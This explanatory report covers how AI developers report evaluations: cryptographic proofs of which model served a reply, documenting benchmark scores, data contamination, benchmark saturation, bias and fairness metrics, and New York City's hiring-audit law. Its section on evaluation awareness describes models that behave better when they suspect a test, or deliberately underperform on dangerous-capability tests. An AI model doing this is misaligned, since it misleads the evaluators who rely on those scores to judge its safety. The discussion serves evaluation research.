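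Auditors can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the replies. Outsiders can usually do this only for models with public weights. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a host's hidden instructions may change the wording of replies so much that an honest company appears to have substituted another model. It also notes that many services discard a model's text when the model calls a tool, such as a search engine or calculator. Its method therefore examines how the model uses tools.

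*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks a model's internal calculations instead of its words. While the model writes a reply, the host records a compact summary of the numbers passing through it. A checker with the same weights then processes the text again and compares the summaries. Different chips produce slightly different numbers, so the method tolerates small discrepancies but still catches changes to the model. It is of little use to customers of a company that keeps its weights secret, unless someone they trust has a copy.

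Anthropic and several academic collaborators have built a prototype, FlashProve, that avoids this limitation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic idea, in which a company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The process has three steps:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights.
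2. For each reply, it computes a proof that weights with that fingerprint produced the reply.
3. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, without learning anything about the weights.

An evaluator could use the same fingerprint to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. A developer could print the fingerprint beside the scores in its system card, so readers would know which weights produced the scores.

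The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to create and then covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. One high-end chip produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second, so it takes around nine seconds to produce this one. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

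Proving which model produced a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, which is far too expensive to do for every conversation. If a company instead had to prove one randomly chosen reply in every 1,000, and could not predict which, its computing costs would rise by less than 10%. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it.

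FlashProve is not ready for that role. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" and demonstrated it on Meta's model, not on Claude. Because Claude helped write the code, the team produced machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the technical paper, the proofs and the running code all match. A proof about the weights also can't show whether the model is safe, or whether the filters around it are the ones the developer tested. The system card still has to cover both.

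### A specimen selection statement

For the invented hospital model, an adequate statement could be quite short:

> We trained 12 variants of one base model and ran our 500-question dosing test once on each. They scored between 81% and 88%, with a median of 85%. We released variant 7, which scored 86%, instead of variant 3, which scored 88%, because variant 3 guessed a dose for 11% of incomplete prescriptions and variant 7 for 4%. On 500 new questions, variant 7 scored 85%. These scores are for version 1.0 at 16-bit precision, with a calculator and without our product's filters. Customers receive an 8-bit copy with the filters on, which scored 84% on the new questions. The fingerprints of both copies are on our website. We will repeat the test and publish the results whenever we change the weights, the precision, the filters or the default instructions.

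Judged by the five tests, a statement like this is most useful against selective reporting because it shows how many candidates the developer tried and how the chosen one performed on new questions. By itself, it reveals little about safety. A developer could also easily claim to have tested 12 variants after testing 40. The count would be much harder to fake if the organization running the test published its own record of every submission.

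## Reporting capability and safety test results

A developer that has explained which model it tested must also explain how it tested it. Two developers could both accurately report 86% on the 500 dosing questions even if one model gives the right dose less than half as often as the other when a nurse asks only once. Unless the developers describe how they got their scores, readers would naturally conclude that the models are equally good.

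### What must accompany a score

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know:

- the exact test, including its version and any subset of the questions
- the model version and the safeguards that were on
- the prompts, including any worked examples
- the tools the model could use
- the number of tries and the rule for combining them
- how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's ability
- who or what graded the answers
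- the margin of error
- how well people do on the same test

The number of tries could explain the two dosing scores. Suppose the first developer gives its model one try at each question, while the second allows four tries and counts a question as correct if any of them succeeds. If all the questions are equally hard for the second model and its tries are independent, a score of 86% means each try succeeds 39% of the time (1 − 0.61⁴ ≈ 0.86). Real questions vary in difficulty, so the second model's single-try score could be anywhere from 39% to 86%. A hospital should prefer the first model until the second developer publishes its single-try score.

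When a test measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon, though, the score from four tries is closer to the real danger, because a determined person can ask many times. The first developer's 86% would then understate what a persistent user could get.

Question format can matter just as much. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model included results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggests no progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which models must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the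 newer model appears better at this work.

OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

### Effort, grading and human comparisons

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities, which includes refining the prompts, providing tools and letting the model reason for longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the effect of reasoning time on a set of simple questions written at Google. Under the strictest scoring rule, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55% on mathematical and rule-following tasks at a low reasoning setting and 98% at a high one. On vision tasks, its score rose only from 67% to 70%. A developer that wants to show its model is incapable of something dangerous has little reason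 to put much effort into elicitation, so a low score is weak evidence of safety if the developer doesn't describe that effort.

Safeguards can also lower a score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer some of these harmless questions, which reduced its score by about four points. On a weapons test, refusals could make a model appear to know less than it does.

Readers need to know how accurate the grader is. Kelly and colleagues used one of Google's models as the grader and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to review the failures. Claude flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. That is reassuring, but the review covered only failures, so it could not measure how many wrong answers the grader had accepted.

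A benchmark's answer key may contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Sixteen had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered every question correctly would therefore be marked at about 84%. A model that scored 95% would have to match at least 11 of the faulty answers, which would be a good reason to suspect that it had access to the key. The reviewers selected questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole exam may differ.

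Human scores help readers judge whether a result is high. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison was also imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

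### How much public records leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often published scores lack such details. They built software that collects results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and volunteers, matches the different names people use for the same model or test, and flags missing information. To decide what to look for, they reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations. By June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

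The study counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric as one result, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For most tests, it checked for only two settings, the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For tests of agents, it also checked for the plan and limits of the evaluation, and no result included either. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied about 17%.

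The 96.5% figure could understate the share of results that nobody can rerun, because a result with both settings might still lack the exact prompt, which a rerun would also need. It could also overstate that share, because software that copies a score from a leaderboard may miss settings that the developer published elsewhere.

Readers can rarely compare reports, because only one organization reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. When several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of math problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations.

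This does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. Ghosh and colleagues also report that scores diverged in only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs reported by several sources, probably because most of those pairs had no two scores on the same metric. Their threshold for divergence does not depend on the size of the test, and on a 30-question test two more correct answers raise the score by almost seven points. Some of the gaps may also be matching errors. Llama 3.2 has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on one benchmark, but Meta released that model in several sizes, and the software may have combined their results.

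They also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, but this mostly reflects how many benchmarks lack a documentation card in the database. The software found a card for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for the others.

The collection also contains only what volunteers contributed and the software could gather, so it isn't a random sample of published results. It overrepresents English-language tests and the largest models. Only 0.8% of the safety benchmark results came solely from developers, which suggests that the collection includes few of the private safety tests in system cards. The percentages are good evidence that missing settings are common on public leaderboards, but they can't be used to estimate how complete a typical system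 card is.

### Three reporting standards

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta, contains 27 questions about a test. Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards each give a short summary of one model's results.

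| | STREAM | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A chemical or biological test in a model report | One model's results on many tests | One test, whichever models take it |
| Model | Exact version and active safeguards | Types of input and output tested; languages tested | Level of access the test requires |
| Prompts and effort | Detailed account of elicitation | Prompting method for each score | Step-by-step procedure |
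| Grading | Who or what graded, and how well graders agreed | Name of the metric | Type of grader and evidence of its reliability |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error and number of runs | No field | How stable results are when conditions change |
| Comparison | Human baseline, or a reason for omitting one | No field | Human or model baselines |
| Interpretation | Results that would rule a danger in or out | Outside risk assessments | Known limitations |

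STREAM is the most useful of the three for judging a single safety result. A developer must state what evidence would overturn its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organization and publish that organization's statement instead. The standard covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a report on a poor test could meet every criterion.

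EvalCards are easier to compare at a glance, and their blank fields can show what wasn't reported. The sample card for a small Qwen model has no entries for safety tests or outside risk assessments. But without margins of error, a reader could easily mistake a chance difference between two cards for a real one.

Eval Factsheets could save developers some repetition, because many model reports can link to the same factsheet. According to the sample factsheet for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the prompt's format can change results by 10%. A developer could link to a factsheet for each test and use STREAM's criteria to report its own model's results.

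Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, checked three reports from spring 2025 against it, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, so each company could have improved by copying the others. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and fully describing the elicitation. The reports came out before STREAM and are now more than a year old, so newer ones may be better.

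Including a sample question improves a report with little effort. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. One example, with dangerous details removed, would have helped a biologist judge the score while revealing almost nothing about the other 32 questions.

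### Overlap with the training data

Train-test overlap is the measured share of a test that also appears in the training data. STREAM's checklist doesn't mention it, and EvalCards have no field for it. An Eval Factsheet can include a warning that a test may have leaked, but not the overlap for a particular model. Developers would have to publish that figure themselves.

Suppose the developer of the hospital model searches its training data for long strings of words from the 500 dosing questions and finds matches for 100 of them. The model answered 98 of those 100 correctly and 332 of the other 400. Its overall score is still 86%, but its score on the questions it probably hadn't seen is 83%. A useful disclosure would give both scores, the number of matching questions and the rule for what counted as a match.

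The 83% may not reflect the model's true ability, since the 400 unmatched questions may be harder than the rest. A search for matching words also misses translations and paraphrases, and finding a question in the data doesn't prove that its answer was there too. If an outside organization keeps its test secret, the developer can't search for the questions, and the organization usually can't search the developer's data.

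Wan and colleagues found that no company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately reports overlap between training and test data. Their indicator covers only capability tests, but overlap can also distort safety tests. A model trained on a published list of harmful requests may learn to refuse those requests without getting better at refusing new ones.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

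In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the best models and those models are approaching the highest score that seems achievable. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they examined.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the random error in that gap. If *R* is the gap divided by its standard error, the index is exp(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small enough to be noise, and they count values of 0.7 or more as high.

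Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 depends heavily on how they estimate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. Their method treats the benchmark as if it had 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points and an index of 0.78, so it counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five categories, and when they used the full number of questions, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little. Their results are therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

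Larger tests were less saturated. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The researchers also conclude that keeping questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. Private questions may still prevent cheating, even though models will eventually improve enough to make the test too easy.

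A test is saturated when every leading model scores near the top. This can be good if the test is valid and the models have mastered the task. It is a problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a developer can no longer use a low score to argue that a model is safe, and the test can't measure how much more dangerous the next model is. The developer then needs a harder test or other evidence, such as a trial of whether the model helps people complete a risky task.

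### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Humanity's First Exam is meant to find differences among models that do well on ordinary tests. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group test the same skill with small changes. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

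The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

A few errors can lower the stricter score a lot. Suppose a model always answers three questions in a group correctly and gets the fourth right on five of its six tries, for a single-try score of 96%. If we pick four of the six tries at random, we leave out the failed one only a third of the time, so the stricter score is 33%. This is why Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about seven points on a single try but by 29 points under the stricter rule.

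Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. This distinction is useful to customers because asking again might expose an occasional error, but a model that fails every time may repeat the same wrong answer. The stricter score is more relevant for the hospital model because many nurses will ask about similar prescriptions in slightly different words.

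The exam includes only questions that at least one of several leading models had gotten wrong, so the 86% doesn't mean that leading models fail at 14% of simple tasks. The exam also has no human baseline for consistency, because each person tried a question only once. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly. If a person's mistakes were independent, that error rate would give them only a 21% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. The stricter score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

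### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. A model might notice that a scenario is artificial or that a prompt resembles a published test. If it then behaves better, its safety score will overstate its safety. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and so look less capable than it is.

In the earlier example, 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass a hidden test, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 5%. If half of the unsafe models that would have failed recognize the test and behave well, the share of unsafe models that pass rises to 60%, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 14%. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, because a model can recognize the style of a test without having seen its questions.

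Recognizing a test does no harm if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. Developers should therefore report how often a model showed signs of suspecting a test and whether it behaved differently when it did. They can also compare how it behaves in obvious tests and in more realistic ones. None of these checks is conclusive, since a model may suspect a test without saying so. Ghosh and colleagues list test awareness among the issues evaluators should address before running a test, when they can still make the scenarios more realistic.

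Judged by the five tests, a fully documented score is much easier to check than a bare percentage, and reporting how consistently a model performs across repeated tries helps separate models that look alike on a single try. Documentation is less useful for showing whether the score tracks safety in real use. It also does little to prevent faking or selective reporting if only the developer knows how many tests it ran and how hard it tried.

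## Reporting fairness benchmarks

A fully documented score can still hide large differences between groups of people. The hospital model's 86% could combine 90% on 400 dosing questions in fluent English with 70% on 100 questions worded the way nurses still learning English might write them. A developer could reveal this gap by publishing both figures. Fairness results in system cards often measure how much a model relies on stereotypes, rather than how its accuracy differs between groups.

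### How BBQ measures stereotyping

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) consists of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are running a book club, and the model is asked who was forgetful (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The options are the older person, the younger person and some version of "unknown". The ambiguous form of the scene contains no evidence either way, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated form adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names. Each scene also comes with the opposite question (here, who was *not* forgetful), which helps to distinguish a stereotype from a general tendency to pick the older person.

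The researchers wrote 325 templates for these scenes, each inspired by a documented stereotype. The templates cover age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation, plus two combinations, including race with gender.

The bias score starts from the answers in which the model picked a person:

*s* = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

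If every such answer fits the stereotype, *s* is 1. If the answers split evenly, it is 0, and if they all go against the stereotype, it is −1. For disambiguated questions, this is the reported score. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply it by the error rate, because a biased answer does more harm if it happens more often:

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × *s*

Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions, choosing "unknown" 980 times and the stereotyped person 20 times. Its accuracy is 98% and *s* is 1, so its reported score is (1 − 0.98) × 1 = 0.02. That looks almost neutral, even though the model followed the stereotype every time it guessed. If its guesses were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 20 matching the stereotype would be about one in a million.

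Very different models can get the same score:

| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against stereotype | *s* | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious but biased | 980 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Careless but nearly balanced | 600 | 210 | 190 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Guessing at random | 334 | 333 | 333 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score for ambiguous questions is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that go against the stereotype, divided by the total. The careless model makes 400 unfounded claims about people and the cautious one makes 20, but the subtraction hides this difference. The random guesser gets the best score of the three. A developer should therefore publish the accuracy and the three counts beside the score.

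Readers also need the results for disambiguated questions, since a model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect score on the ambiguous ones. Suppose there are 1,000 disambiguated questions, and the correct answer fits the stereotype in half of them. A model gets 490 of those 500 right but only 470 of the others, and picks the wrong person whenever it errs. It gives 520 stereotyped answers and 480 that go against the stereotype, for a bias score of 0.04, which here equals the gap in accuracy between the two halves (98% and 94%). A sensible minimum is to report a bias score and a measure of correctness for both ambiguous and disambiguated questions, as *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) does in its study of small models that only look neutral.

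Parrish and colleagues warn against treating a BBQ score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased. Most categories have only 25 templates, and all the templates concern stereotypes familiar in the United States. A hospital in Kraków would therefore learn little from BBQ about how a model treats Ukrainian patients. An average can also hide a strong bias on one subject. In a scene about two students' dorm rooms, one of the models they tested named the obese student as the sloppy one 80% of the time and never named the other student.

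### What model reports publish on bias

Reporting on bias varies widely. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, note that the report on Mistral's Mixtral model gives results on BBQ and one other bias test, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 report mentions a BBQ evaluation. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro focuses more on its safety and review processes, and the DeepSeek 3 report has little or no explicit discussion of bias. All of these models have successors.

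Anthropic's recent summaries cover fairness only briefly. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, or "bias and integrity". The summary in the Sonnet 5 card has nearly the same sentence. Readers who don't know how the earlier models performed learn only that the results changed little.

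Combined scores can also hide a model's poor results in one language from the people who speak it. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when used without a system prompt. This rate covers seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. If each language had the same number of prompts, the model could have scored about 97% in six of them and 81% in the seventh.

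Tests of hateful content are easy to mistake for tests of fairness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful requests that combine text and images, though the difference was not statistically significant. This test measures whether the model responds safely to requests it shouldn't fulfil, so a model could refuse them all and still give worse medical advice to patients with foreign names.

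Even a specific number can be hard to interpret. One model's bias sheet, in a copy posted on Hugging Face, gives BBQ results by category and identifies age as the worst, with an accuracy of 0.75 on ambiguous questions and a bias score of −0.56. Under the formula for ambiguous questions, a model with 75% accuracy can't score below −0.25, so −0.56 must be a different quantity or in different units. If it is the unscaled *s*, 78% of the model's guesses went against the stereotype, a strong leaning. If it is a percentage, the guesses were almost evenly balanced. Unlike many reports, the sheet does at least name the category where the model did worst.

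### Why error rates can't all be equal

Stereotype scores are of little use for judging a system that classifies people, such as one that screens job applicants. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-books the slots of those it flags. A patient who is wrongly flagged turns up on time and has to wait. Three measures describe the model's mistakes:

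- The **false positive rate** is the share of patients who keep their appointments that the model wrongly flags.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of patients who miss their appointments that the model fails to flag.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged patients who do miss their appointments.

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that it is generally impossible for all three to be the same for every group when the groups have different base rates, here the share of patients who miss appointments. The table gives an example with base rates of 30% and 50%.

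| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss their appointment | 30 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 24 | 40 |
| Keep their appointment | 70 | 50 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 6 | 10 |
| Precision | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 6 ÷ 70 = 8.6% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |

The model has the same precision and the same false negative rate for both groups, but a reliable patient in Group B is more than twice as likely to lose a slot as one in Group A. The other two measures and the base rate *p* determine the false positive rate:

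false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

With a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the false positive rate is 0.2 × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which rises with the base rate. A more accurate model could lower Group B's false positive rate to 8.6% without missing more absences, but its precision for Group B would then be about 90%, so a flag would be more reliable for Group B than for the other group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or in special cases, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

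The clinic's claim of equal precision and its patients' complaints about unequal false positive rates could both be true, so a report must state which measure the developer chose to equalize and why. If the clinic double-books flagged patients, the false positive rate seems most important, because wrongly flagged patients are harmed by the mistake. If it phones them with a reminder instead, the false negative rate matters more, because the patients it overlooks don't get a reminder.

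The developer of a general-purpose model can't make this choice in advance, since it doesn't know what customers will use the model for. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore argues against prescribing an outcome, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, and recommends that developers disclose the context and test how a system behaves under different designs and inputs. That is reasonable for the developer, but the clinic knows how it uses the predictions. It should publish the counts for each group so that readers can calculate whichever measure they want.

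### Whether benchmark scores predict unfairness in use

In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum and colleagues tested whether simple bias benchmarks agree with more realistic tests. They gave seven models three simple tests adapted from earlier research on gender and occupation, the kind that might show whether a model assumes a nurse is a woman. They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English, and measured the same bias in those texts. They found no correspondence between the two kinds of test. The model that looked least biased on a simple test was also the least biased on a realistic one only as often as chance would predict, about one time in seven.

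On this evidence, a customer who chose a model by its benchmark score would have done as well choosing at random. But the study covers only seven models, so a single correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It also covers only one kind of bias, and even its realistic tests don't measure harm, because the stories harmed nobody. Despite these limits, the burden is on developers to show that a benchmark predicts something their customers would notice.

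Benchmarks that reward identical treatment can also penalize a model for correct answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that compulsory military service in the United States applies to men but not to women, so a model that ignored sex would get the law wrong. They also argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They divide their 16,000 test questions, which cover eight scenarios, into questions of fact, such as the one about military service, and questions of value, such as the one about insults. They tested ten models and found that recognizing relevant differences is a separate skill from avoiding stereotypes, and that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at recognizing those differences. In a hospital, a model that treated men and women identically might recommend a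 drug without asking whether the patient was pregnant.

It is less clear why models do badly on such questions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often recognize the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Scores improved significantly on four benchmarks when the researchers had models identify these differences before deciding. A poor score may therefore partly reflect how the tester asked, which is a problem for fairness tests in general.

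Vladimirova and colleagues demonstrated how large that problem can be. They had one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt and counted the replies that contained stereotyped keywords. These are the rates for whichever of the four groups fared worst:

| Kind of prompt | Worst group's rate |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
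| Continue a story | 23% |
| Summarize a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who flagged any rate above 5% would flag all four groups with the story prompts and none with the memos. Both audits would be accurate, and a developer could publish whichever it preferred.

The experiment is better evidence that prompts affect stereotyping than that the model treats groups unequally. Story prompts produced more stereotyped words about every group, and across all prompts combined, the groups differed by no more than six percentage points on any measure. A worst-group figure also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best score among several variants does. Each rate in the table comes from about 200 replies. If all four groups had a true rate of 5% and the replies were independent, the highest of the four measured rates would average about 6.6%. The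 6.5% for job applicants therefore doesn't show that the model treats any group worse than the others. Worst-group figures are still worth publishing, because averages hide the people most affected, but they should appear with a margin of error and the other groups' results.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers add a "Fairness Card" to their reports. It would list the harms and groups the developer considered, including combinations of groups such as Muslim women, along with the prompts, sampling settings, scoring method and passing threshold. It would also describe what the developer did to reduce bias, how much this reduced the model's usefulness, and how the developer will monitor the model after release.

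The most original requirement concerns refusals, which many audits discard as missing data. If a model refuses 10% of one group's medical questions and 2% of another's, but answers the rest equally well, an audit of the answers alone would show no difference. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research that found refusal gaps by gender, nationality and religion, although their own small model almost never refused. They concede that a developer could still pick prompts that make its model look good on the card, and that the card doesn't establish which definition of fairness is right.

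### How much detail developers give

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It scored each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance, privacy and environmental impact. The scores were 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

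Some of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party studies of each subject and, apart from leaderboards, kept mainly peer-reviewed work, which is likely to score high for detail. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped. The comparison shows that outsiders publish more useful studies of bias than developers do, but it doesn't show that a typical outsider is more than three times as thorough.

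Differences between developers are more informative. The table gives average scores for two of the subjects that bear most directly on fairness.

| Developer | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| AI21 Labs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

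AI21 Labs came third in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can be fairly open overall and still publish nothing on fairness when it releases a model. These scores, like the Index, measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests or the results.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined, but their quarterly averages are less clear. The average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rebounded to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last they covered. Some quarters include only a handful of models. Changes within a single company are better evidence. Meta reported bias results in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

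The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company employee said of bias that "it's not a priority right now" and cited the political climate. The same employee said that evaluations often run only if they help the product or "if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said businesses worry more about toxic output because it can embarrass them. That fits the finding that developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Ten interviews can't show how common these views are, but the remark about regulation raises the question of what happens when a law does require fairness figures.

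### New York City's mandatory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required annual bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to choose among job candidates. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must do the audit, and the employer must publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require employers to meet that threshold.

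For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of these audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code. The low number doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because they have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

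In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so the law has made some unflattering results public. But missing data makes the other results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. Under this worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex.

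Some audits revealed almost nothing about the hiring tool. An employer can rely on data pooled from other companies, even if little or none of the data comes from its own hiring. Auditors can use test data when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so such an audit will usually find no bias, whatever the tool does in practice.

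The required measure can also miss discrimination. For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, it will interview no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, raised this kind of objection before enforcement began and recommended comparing the whole range of scores. They work at Holistic AI, which sells such audits, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

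Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

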